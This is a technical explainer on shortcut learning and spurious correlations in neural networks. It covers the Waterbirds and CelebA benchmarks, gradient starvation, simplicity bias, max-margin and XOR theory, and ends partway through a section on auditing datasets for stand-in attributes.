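# Shortcut learning and brittle partial solutions in neural networks: finding, measuring, judging and fixing them

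## What shortcuts, partial solutions and distribution shift are

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network solves its task by relying on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in all the data the network is later used on. The network scores well on test data that resemble its training data, but its accuracy drops when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, lists cases from medical diagnosis, animal recognition, sentiment classification and sheet-metal manufacturing. A network can also fail without a misleading cue if it has learned a partial solution, which is a method that works for some of the inputs its task covers and fails on the others.

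Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a much-cited example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that a classifier detected pneumonia well on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital with near-perfect accuracy. One clue was a metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the image, in a slightly different position at each hospital.

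Knowing which hospital a scan came from can help a lot in predicting illness when hospitals differ in the share of their patients who are ill. If two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 40% of the scans from one show pneumonia against 2% from the other, a model that identifies only the hospital will rank a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, the same model does no better than chance, and at a third hospital its output is meaningless.

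### Distribution shift

The move from familiar hospitals to new ones is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, in the same proportions, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Developers usually make a test set by splitting one pool of data at random, so the test set is in-distribution. Such a test set could not have exposed the hospital cue, because the cue worked there too.

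Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, describe the data as a mixture of domains. A domain $d$ might be a hospital, a camera or a demographic group, and each has its own fixed distribution $P_d$. Only the mixing weights $q_d$ change between training and test:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d .$$

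Under a domain shift, the test domains do not appear in the training data, like the new hospitals in the pneumonia case. Koh and colleagues call the problem of handling this "domain generalisation". Under a subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in the training data and only the proportions change.

The type of shift affects how developers measure failures. With a subpopulation shift, the developer already has examples from every domain and can score each one separately, so it is natural to report the worst score. With a domain shift, the developer has no examples from the new domains and has to hold out whole hospitals or cameras as stand-ins. Koh and colleagues typically report the average over these. Real problems often combine both shifts. For example, Koh and colleagues test a land-use classifier on satellite images from later years than it trained on, which is a domain shift,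 and also want it to be accurate in every world region, which involves subpopulation shift. The classifier's accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

### Core features, spurious features and the Waterbirds data

A core feature is a property of the input whose relation to the answer holds both in training and under the shift. A spurious feature's relation to the answer holds in training but breaks under the shift. For pneumonia, the shape of a lung opacity would be a core feature, and the metal token is a spurious one.

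Some spurious correlations exist in the world itself, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how the data was collected. If one photographer who signs his work took all of a dataset's waterbird pictures, the signature would predict the label. *Navigating Shortcuts* calls the first kind "world-induced" and the second "sampling-induced". Better sampling can remove the correlation with the signature, but even a representative sample of the world would show most waterbirds on water.

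The field's standard test case also uses birds and backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) from landbirds (every other species in the source collection). The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on its matching background. The test set splits each class evenly between water and land backgrounds.

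Label and background together define four groups. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images in total, with only 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024), which proposes a way to find such groups automatically, lists the counts for all four groups, and they match these figures.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
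| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |
| All | 4,795 | 5,794 | |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four training counts but matches them to the groups in a different order, so the 3,498 landbirds on land appear as waterbirds on water. That order is wrong, because Sagawa and colleagues' own description gives 56 waterbirds on land.

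Consider a rule that answers "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background, without regard to the bird. Its accuracy on any set of images is simply the share of images whose background matches the bird. On the training set that is

$$\frac{3{,}498 + 1{,}057}{4{,}795} = \frac{4{,}555}{4{,}795} \approx 95.0\%.$$

On the test set the share is $(2{,}255 + 642)/5{,}794 = 50\%$, and it would be 50% for any ratio of landbirds to waterbirds, so long as each class is evenly split. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is 0%, because the rule gets every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong. It would be a mistake to read the 50% as chance level. A rule that ignores the image and always answers "landbird" gets 77.8% on the same test set, since landbirds outnumber waterbirds there. (It too has a worst-group accuracy of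 0%.)

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that average. The formula does not favour the bird over the background, and networks often learn to rely on the background, for reasons that belong to the theory of training.

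A network trained with ERM is rarely as bad as the background-only rule, though it can come close. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56. On the test images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. (Their average weights the groups by their training proportions, so it should be compared with the rule's 95.0%, not its 50%.) When they stopped training early, the average was 93.8% and the worst group fell to 6.7%, nearly what the background alone would give. *ExMap* reports 76.8% on the worst group for its own ERM network of the same type. Because results vary this much, a worst-group figure for "ordinary training" means little without the training settings.

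### Where shortcuts sit among decision rules

Any trained classifier implements a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to answers. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules into four nested classes and illustrate them with a toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

1. All possible rules. Most solve nothing. A rule that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel fails on the training images themselves, since moons have white pixels as well.
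2. Rules that solve the training set. Some of these overfit: they give the right output on the training images and the wrong one on fresh images from the same source.
3. Rules that also solve an in-distribution test set. Shortcuts are in this class.
4. The intended rule, which keeps working on out-of-distribution tests where shortcuts fail.

A shortcut is a rule that works on new data resembling the training data but fails when the data changes in ways the intended rule would handle. Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network on toy pictures of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so at least three rules fit the data equally well: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels. The network learned to go by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout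 but dropped to random guessing when the objects were moved around.

An out-of-distribution test rules out only the rules that fail on it. If the network had counted pixels, moving the objects would not have changed its accuracy, and only a test with varied sizes would have caught it. Passing one out-of-distribution test is therefore weak evidence that a network has reached the fourth class. The classes are also less distinct than the scheme suggests. A real network usually mixes cues, and the background-only rule gets 5% of the Waterbirds training images wrong, so it solves the training set only if that much error is acceptable.

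The intended rule is the input-output relation that the people who set the task want for every input in scope. Geirhos and colleagues concede that for complex problems this rule is mostly impossible to write down. It can differ from the rule a human would follow, since in medicine, for example, the aim may be to do better than a doctor.

### A formal definition, and why there are several

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a compact definition in terms of conditional independence. Split the input into two parts, $z = (z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{spurious}})$, and let $y$ be the answer. The labels are correct if

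$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment},$$

where $\perp$ stands for independence. In words: during training the spurious part carries information about the answer beyond what the core part supplies, and during deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning means that the predictor relies on the spurious part. A dataset can thus contain a spurious feature without any given model taking the shortcut.

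Their own experiment fits the definition closely. The model had to predict how often one optimisation algorithm would beat another on a given problem, from numerical summaries of the problem's objective function (the quantity to minimise). Both algorithms only compare objective values, so stretching the scale of those values while keeping their order changes some of the summaries but not the right answer. The model's $R^2$, the share of variation it explains, was 0.85 on the ordinary test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to summaries that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 on both.

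Under this definition, the background in Waterbirds may not count as spurious. If the bird's appearance fully determines the label, the background adds no information about the label once the bird is known, even in the skewed training set, so the training condition fails. The definition needs core features that leave some doubt about the label, as blurred photographs or noisy measurements do. For clean data, a looser criterion works better: the background alone predicts the label strongly in the training set and not at all in the balanced test set.

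"Shortcut" has no generally agreed definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) identifies three in use: a feature that works in-distribution but fails under shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. It adds a fourth, which compares two features by how far each misleads the model on pairs of examples where the features conflict. One of the paper's theorems is that, if a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut feature relative to that core feature. A definition this broad is convenient for proofs but of little help in an audit, where it has to separate shortcuts from ordinary error.

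The causal definition of a spurious correlation is traditional in statistics, but under it, useful features can count as spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase drives both and neither causes the other, yet the brightness of the night would predict the tide fairly well and would continue to do so. In the machine-learning papers they surveyed, very few researchers used a causal definition. Most judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, generalised, would be used by a human, or did harm.

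Papers also disagree about how strong a spurious correlation can be. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one class. *Navigating Shortcuts* correctly objects that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its matching background, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The network's worst-group accuracy on mixed backgrounds was 38.4%. *Navigating Shortcuts* instead calls a correlation spurious whenever it links the answer to a feature that is not relevant to the task. This definition covers perfect correlations, but it relies on human judgement about what is relevant. If the task were to classify habitats, for example, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird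 would be the spurious one.

The definition by shift is the most practical for finding and repairing failures, because developers can test for it. But the developer has to specify the shift, since a feature is spurious relative to a particular change in the data. If deployment matched the training set in every respect, no feature would count as spurious.

### Three faults that look alike from outside

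A network that does well on average but badly on some inputs may be relying on the wrong cue. Examples include the X-ray classifier that relied on which hospital an image came from and the rule that uses only an image's background.

A network may also compute the right thing for only some inputs. Geirhos and colleagues note that a high average test score requires only a function that is approximately correct on a subset of inputs covering most of the probability. Imagine a network that adds two numbers column by column and never carries. It reads the right digits and combines them correctly whenever no carry is needed. If 95% of the training sums need no carry, it scores 95% overall, the same as the background-only rule on Waterbirds, and 0% on the sums that need a carry. The network uses no spurious cue, but its method is incomplete and brittle, meaning that its accuracy falls sharply when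 inputs leave the range or proportions of the training data. A table of scores by group would look the same for this network and the background-only one, so telling a wrong cue from a partial solution requires other evidence.

The remaining possibility is that the network has the right representation but uses it unreliably. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on their own rebuild of Waterbirds. An ERM network trained with the usual 95% match between bird and background scored 73.8% on its worst group. When they tested the same network on birds against a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The network trained without any mismatched backgrounds, whose worst-group accuracy had been 38.4%, reached 94% on grey. Both networks had learned the features needed to recognise the birds, but their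 final layers gave the background too much weight.

These networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, which may have supplied much of their ability to recognize birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in networks trained from scratch on images made of two stacked halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was easy to read but spurious, and the bottom half showed the object that determined the label. When the two halves agreed in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Blacking out the top half doesn't reliably show whether a network has learned the bottom object, because a black area looks more like a 1 (which has few white pixels) than a 0, so the network might still be using the top half. They therefore looked for the bottom object in the network's internal activations, the numbers its units produce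 for a given image. They could identify the two easier kinds of object, handwritten digits and clothing, from the activations with high accuracy. They could not do this for photographs of cars and trucks unless some training images had mismatched halves. A network can therefore fail to learn the core feature, and this has to be checked in each case.

### Terms for looking inside a network

They used a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. With the stacked images, for example, the probe could recover an object that the network's answers ignored.

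Researchers find out what a network uses by intervening on its activity. In an ablation, they remove or neutralise part of that activity, for instance by setting some units to zero or to their average value, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy one component's activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. For example, if the two inputs show the same landbird on land and on water, and copying a component's activations flips the answer, that component carries the background's influence on the answer.

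A circuit is a subset of a network's components that accounts for the network's behaviour on a given task. In the adding network above, the circuit would be the components that combine the digits in each column, and tracing it would show that nothing passes a carry from one column to the next.

Tracing is harder under superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and can interfere. A layer of 100 units might hold several hundred features if few of them are active at once. Ablating a unit may then affect information about the bird as well as the background. To separate the features, researchers can train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite activations as a combination of a few units from a large set. Many of these units can be given a meaning. If one responds to water and little else, a researcher can switch it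 off and keep most of the information about the bird.

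## Why ordinary training favours shortcuts

ERM minimises the average loss, and a cue that is right 95% of the time can remove most of that average. Take two equally common classes and the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the network's output multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1). A positive margin means a right answer, and a larger one means a more confident right answer. A network that outputs 0 for everything has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$ per example. A network that reads only the cue does best with 95% confidence in it, which gives a loss of

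$$-0.95\log 0.95 - 0.05\log 0.05 = 0.199.$$

Predicting from the cue alone removes 71% of the loss. Three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 5% of examples where the cue points to the wrong answer.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a network that uses the core feature could reduce the loss to zero. We also need to explain why gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, tends to reach the shortcut first and often stays there.

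### Gradient starvation

Under the logistic loss, an example almost stops influencing training once the network gets it confidently right. For a network with output $f(x)$, the gradient is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+e^{m_i}}\; y_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

The fraction is the example's gradient weight, which scales the example's effect on every parameter, including those that could come to detect the core feature. At the start the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. Once the shortcut gives the example a margin of 4, the weight is $1/(1+e^4) = 0.018$. The example now contributes about one twenty-eighth as much to learning the core feature, although that feature is as visible in it as before.

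The exceptions' weights rise instead, because the shortcut gives them a margin of −4 and so a weight of 0.982. If they make up 5% of the data, the average weight is $0.95 \times 0.018 + 0.05 \times 0.982 = 0.066$, and about three quarters of it comes from the exceptions. Whether the network then learns the core feature depends largely on how it fits the exceptions.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let $z_j^*$ be the trained network's response to feature $j$, and $s_i$ the strength of feature $i$ (roughly, how readily a change in the parameters moves the outputs along it). Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

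$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the network's final response to the other. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when training examples carry a little of both. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters.

Pezeshki and colleagues showed the effect in a network of ordinary width, with two layers and 500 hidden units, trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line separated the classes, the network used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes by a narrow gap using only the horizontal coordinate. The network then ignored the vertical coordinate, and longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not make the network use it again.

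They also trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% on the worst group. Adding a penalty that keeps the outputs near a set value, and so stops the gradient weights from vanishing, raised the worst group to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, since the penalty acts on the margins and uses no information about gender, although it had four settings to tune.

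Their test on coloured digits is harder to interpret. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy. But a quarter of the labels are wrong by design, so shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicts it about 85% of the time in training. Minimising the average loss would therefore favour colour even without starvation.

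Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by following the arrows, even though the book still contains the information needed to play chess. In their view, the fault is that the network fails to learn chess, not that it learns the arrows. A remedy for this fault doesn't have to erase the shortcut, as long as the network keeps learning the other features. If every future position also came with an arrow, gradient starvation would do no harm and might even prevent overfitting.

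### Simplicity bias

Starvation explains how a feature learned early holds back later ones, but not which feature is learned early. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that it is the simplest one. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. For example, a network could use colour to tell white swans from bears with a simple boundary, but it would mistake polar bears for swans. Shape almost always works but needs a complicated boundary.

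Shah and colleagues built data with 50 input coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. A single threshold on one coordinate separated the classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed four thresholds. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values between examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others at once had no effect, and this held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. When the simple coordinate was removed, the same networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough capacity to use them.

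On images with a digit stacked above a car or truck, like those of Kirichenko and colleagues, the standard image networks MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 also relied only on the digit. GoogLeNet did so even though it reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Networks can rely on the simple feature even when it is the worse predictor. In another version of the data, the simple coordinate allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of the others, now with seven bands, allowed 100%. Fully connected networks still used only the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on test data from the same source. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, above the 95% possible with the simple coordinate alone, so the networks had probably memorised many of the training examples that this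 coordinate misclassifies.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. The data has one single-cut coordinate, one three-band coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the single-cut coordinate are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the three-band coordinate, where $d$ is the number of coordinates.

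Applying any of this to real shortcuts requires assuming that spurious features are simple, which Shah and colleagues state as a hypothesis. The assumption is plausible for a metal token or a water background, but nobody can count the straight pieces a decision boundary would need to classify photographs by background. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because the field had no general definition of a feature. They provide a definition and establish the bias under it, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

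Simplicity bias can also produce partial solutions when there is no misleading cue. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can harm some groups because they are more complex for the model, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcuts. Balancing the groups would therefore not fix this kind of failure.

### Shortcuts when no information is missing

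Networks trained on Waterbirds use the background and networks trained on CelebA use gender, even though the bird or the hair determines the label and the best possible predictor would ignore the shortcut. One common explanation of shortcut learning, which Tanaka and colleagues build into their definition, is that the core feature leaves some doubt about the label and the shortcut helps to resolve it. That cannot explain these two cases, because the core feature leaves no doubt.

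Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study why training favours shortcuts using tasks that rule out the easy explanations. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label and has the same distribution in every domain. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, is independent of the core feature once the label is known, and is a separate input, so the model doesn't have to disentangle the two.

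In the simplest such task, long training leads a linear classifier away from the shortcut. Let the core input equal the label, $x_1 = y$, and let the spurious input $x_2$ equal $y$ in a share $p$ of examples and $-y$ in the rest. A linear classifier with weights $w_1, w_2$ gives ordinary examples a margin of $w_1 + w_2$ and exceptions a margin of $w_1 - w_2$. On linearly separable data, long training with the logistic loss leads towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Here those weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious input.

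Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failures seen in practice to two kinds of skew. The statistical skew comes from the unequal numbers of ordinary examples and exceptions, which keep gradient descent away from the max-margin solution for a very long time. The four-point task is simple enough to show this exactly. Write $a$ for the margin on ordinary examples and $b$ for the margin on exceptions. With small steps from zero weights,

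$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2p}{1+e^{a}}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \frac{2(1-p)}{1+e^{b}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. With $p = 0.95$, the first margin initially grows 19 times as fast as the second. The gap between them approaches $\log 19 = 2.94$, so $w_2$ settles near 1.47 while $w_1$ grows only logarithmically. At $t = 1{,}000$ the ratio $w_2/w_1$ is 0.25, and at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ it is still 0.11. This classifier gets all four kinds of point right, but it would fail if the spurious input were much larger at test time than in training.

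The geometric skew affects even the max-margin classifier. Real examples vary, so separating many of them takes larger weights than separating a few. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the spurious feature for the many ordinary examples and other inputs for the few exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in their easy tasks, linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present.

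Puli, Zhang and colleagues work out a similar argument in detail in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023). Their model has one shortcut input of size $B$, one core input equal to the label, and many inputs of random noise. A classifier that uses only the core input needs squared weights that sum to 1 to give every example a margin of 1. With $B = 10$, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives ordinary examples the same margin with a squared weight of only 0.01. The exceptions then have a margin of −1, and the other inputs must add 2 to bring it up to 1.

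In high dimensions each example's noise is nearly unique, so the classifier can fit each exception by adding a little of that exception's noise pattern to its weights. With $k$ exceptions and $d$ noise inputs, this adds about $4k/d$ to the squared norm of the weights. For 10 exceptions and 10,000 noise inputs that is 0.004, which brings the total to 0.014. Chance overlaps between noise patterns raise the total, but it stays far below the 1 needed to use the core feature. The max-margin classifier has the smallest norm, so it favours the shortcut plus memorised exceptions over the core feature. Puli and colleagues prove that it depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature whenever exceptions are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions and $B$ is large enough.

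In one experiment, a linear model with 300 inputs was trained on 1,000 examples, about 10% of them exceptions, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It got about 90% of new ordinary examples right, but only about 30% of new exceptions. The model had fewer parameters than training examples, so this failure does not require overparameterisation, which earlier work often blamed. Comparing accuracy on training exceptions and new exceptions can also help diagnose a real network. If the network fits the training exceptions but fails on new ones, it has probably memorised the training exceptions, and more passes through the same data are unlikely to help.

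Definitions based on missing information therefore leave out real cases of shortcut learning, and cleaner labels or sharper images may not be enough to prevent it. Puli and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which can be low even when margins are very unequal, as long as all are large. They prove that in the same model, when there are fewer inputs than examples, a classifier with equal margins on all examples must use only the core input.

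### The XOR theorem

Until recently, proofs about shortcut learning mostly covered linear models, linearised networks or modified training procedures. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network whose layers are trained together by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

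Each input is a list of $d$ values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and neither value predicts the label on its own. The third value is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining values are random. Every batch consists of fresh examples.

The theorem assumes small initial weights, a small learning rate, large batches and a sufficiently wide network. It also assumes that $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, so exceptions become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. Under these conditions, with high probability, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. In one version of the theorem, this takes about as much data as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a spurious feature.

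The proof tracks the weights through training and shows that both features at first grow at similar exponential rates, but the spurious feature has a head start of about $\sqrt{d}$ because a single input carries a signal about the label. Once the spurious feature dominates, the ordinary examples have large margins and their gradient weights shrink exponentially, which slows the learning of XOR. This is the same suppression as in gradient starvation, but in a network that learns its own features.

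The theorem does not establish whether the network later learns XOR if exceptions remain a fixed share of the data. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough $\lambda$, several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. The spurious feature weakened but did not disappear, and separate sets of neurons represented the two features.

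LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single neuron. The shortcut settles at a margin of $\gamma^* = \log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$, where the pull of the exceptions balances that of the ordinary examples. The XOR feature then grows from a small initial size $s_0$ and overtakes the shortcut at time

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}.$$

The factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is the average gradient weight once the shortcut has settled. The table gives the formula's values for $s_0 = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.05.

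| Share of exceptions | Shortcut margin when settled | Average gradient weight (0.5 at the start) | Steps until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.095 | about 370 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.020 | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.002 | about 8,100 |

The step counts apply only to this idealised neuron, but they show why the number of exceptions matters so much and why stopping early can leave a network relying on the shortcut. They probably overstate the benefit of longer training, because the neuron gets fresh examples at every step and so has nothing to memorise. Real training repeats the same examples many times, and once a network has memorised the exceptions, it gets almost no gradient from them.

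### A prediction about batch size

Li and colleagues model training as an evolutionary game. Each training example is a player, its strategy is to strengthen either a core subnetwork or a shortcut subnetwork, and its payoff is the drop in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and examples occasionally switch strategies at random. Li and colleagues prove that, as these random switches become rare, every example ends up using the shortcut strategy if each training step uses the full dataset, and the core strategy if the steps use small batches. They also link noise in the inputs to a stronger shortcut bias.

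This implies that, with everything else fixed, smaller batches should reduce reliance on the shortcut, a prediction that takes little compute to test. A fair test would match the number of updates as well as the number of passes through the data, since small batches give more updates per pass.

The evidence so far is thin. On coloured digits, full-batch training and training in batches of 128 both fitted the training set perfectly, and they scored 97.10% and 98.06% on ordinary test data. The difference is small and does not measure accuracy under a shift. The network's gradients did separate the images by colour after full-batch training and by digit class after small-batch training, as the theory predicts. But the proofs assume that the two subnetworks exist and barely interact. Taken literally, the small-batch theorem is also too optimistic, because most networks already train on small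 batches and still learn shortcuts. Varying the batch size also did not help in the search by Shah and colleagues. Smaller batches may still reduce a network's reliance on shortcuts without eliminating it.

### How far the proofs reach

The proofs cover much simpler models than the experiments do.

| Account | Proved for | Experiments on trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient starvation (Pezeshki and colleagues) | Very wide, linearised networks with two coupled features | ResNet-50 on CelebA |
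| Simplicity bias (Shah and colleagues) | One hidden layer, constructed data | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and others on stacked images |
| Geometric and statistical skews (Nagarajan and colleagues) | Linear classifiers on easy tasks | Fully connected networks and ResNets on modified digits and small photographs |
| Max-margin preference (Puli and colleagues) | Linear classifiers with random noise inputs | Neural networks on similar data; vision and language tasks with a changed loss |
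| Shortcut learned first and XOR held back (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | Two-layer networks with vanishingly few exceptions | Small simulations of the same model |
| Batch-size effect (Li and colleagues) | A game with assumed subnetworks | A small fully connected network on coloured digits |

None of these proofs covers transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Researchers have seen large language models use shortcuts, but this doesn't show which mechanism is responsible, because starvation, simplicity bias and memorised exceptions can all produce the same errors. Experiments that change only one suspected cause, such as the test of the output penalty on CelebA, give better evidence.

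## Finding candidate shortcuts from the data and the model's answers

A developer can look for shortcuts using only the data and the model's answers, in six steps: write down the intended rule and its scope, list attributes that could stand in for the answer, audit the data, withhold the input that should matter, test the model on inputs where a listed attribute and the correct answer disagree, and stratify the results. These steps produce candidate shortcuts, and confirming one often requires examining the network's internals.

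In an invented example, a network predicts from a slide of tumour tissue whether the tumour carries a particular mutation. In a set of 1,000 tumours, 200 have another property, marker M, and 120 of those carry the mutation. Of the other 800, 40 carry it. If M visibly changes the tissue, the network could learn to recognise M and learn nothing about the mutation itself.

### The intended rule and the list of stand-ins

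The written rule should state what evidence the model should base its answer on and which cases it must get right. For the tumour network, the rule might be to predict the mutation from its own effects on the tissue, in patients with and without M, on slides from any hospital that uses the tool. Under this rule, M is a shortcut. But if the hospital only wanted to decide whose tumour to send for molecular testing first, and future patients would resemble these 1,000, a prediction based on M might be good enough. Developers should settle the rule before they see any results, because afterwards they may be tempted to narrow it to the cases the model gets right.

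The list of stand-ins should go well beyond age and sex. It helps to ask who collected the data, where, when and with what equipment, who wrote the labels, which other conditions tend to accompany the answer, and what the software did to the files. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) gives some examples that are easy to overlook. In a set of intensive-care records, missing temperatures were entered as a negative number, so a model predicting death could detect which patients had no temperature on record. In a set of medical notes labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty gave more information about the label than the patient's race or sex in two of the three tasks. Specialty can also indicate sex and race, since the gynaecology and obstetrics patients were all female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

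### Auditing the data

Drenkow and colleagues built G-AUDIT, a procedure that gives each attribute on such a list two scores. Computing them doesn't require the model suspected of using a shortcut.

An attribute's utility is the amount of information it gives about the label. For an attribute $A$ and a label $Y$, it is the mutual information

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. In the invented example, 16% of tumours carry the mutation, so the uncertainty about the label is 0.634 bits. Knowing M reduces it to $0.2 \times 0.971 + 0.8 \times 0.286 = 0.423$ bits. The utility of M is the difference, 0.211 bits, or a third of the original uncertainty. (G-AUDIT rescales this figure and corrects it for chance, so that a perfect stand-in scores 1.)

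Detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. The tumour network never receives the database column that records M, so M is a risk only if it can be detected from the slide. To measure detectability, G-AUDIT splits the dataset into parts, trains a model on all but one of them to predict the attribute, and collects its predictions on the part left out. After repeating this for every part, it computes the mutual information between the predictions and the true values.

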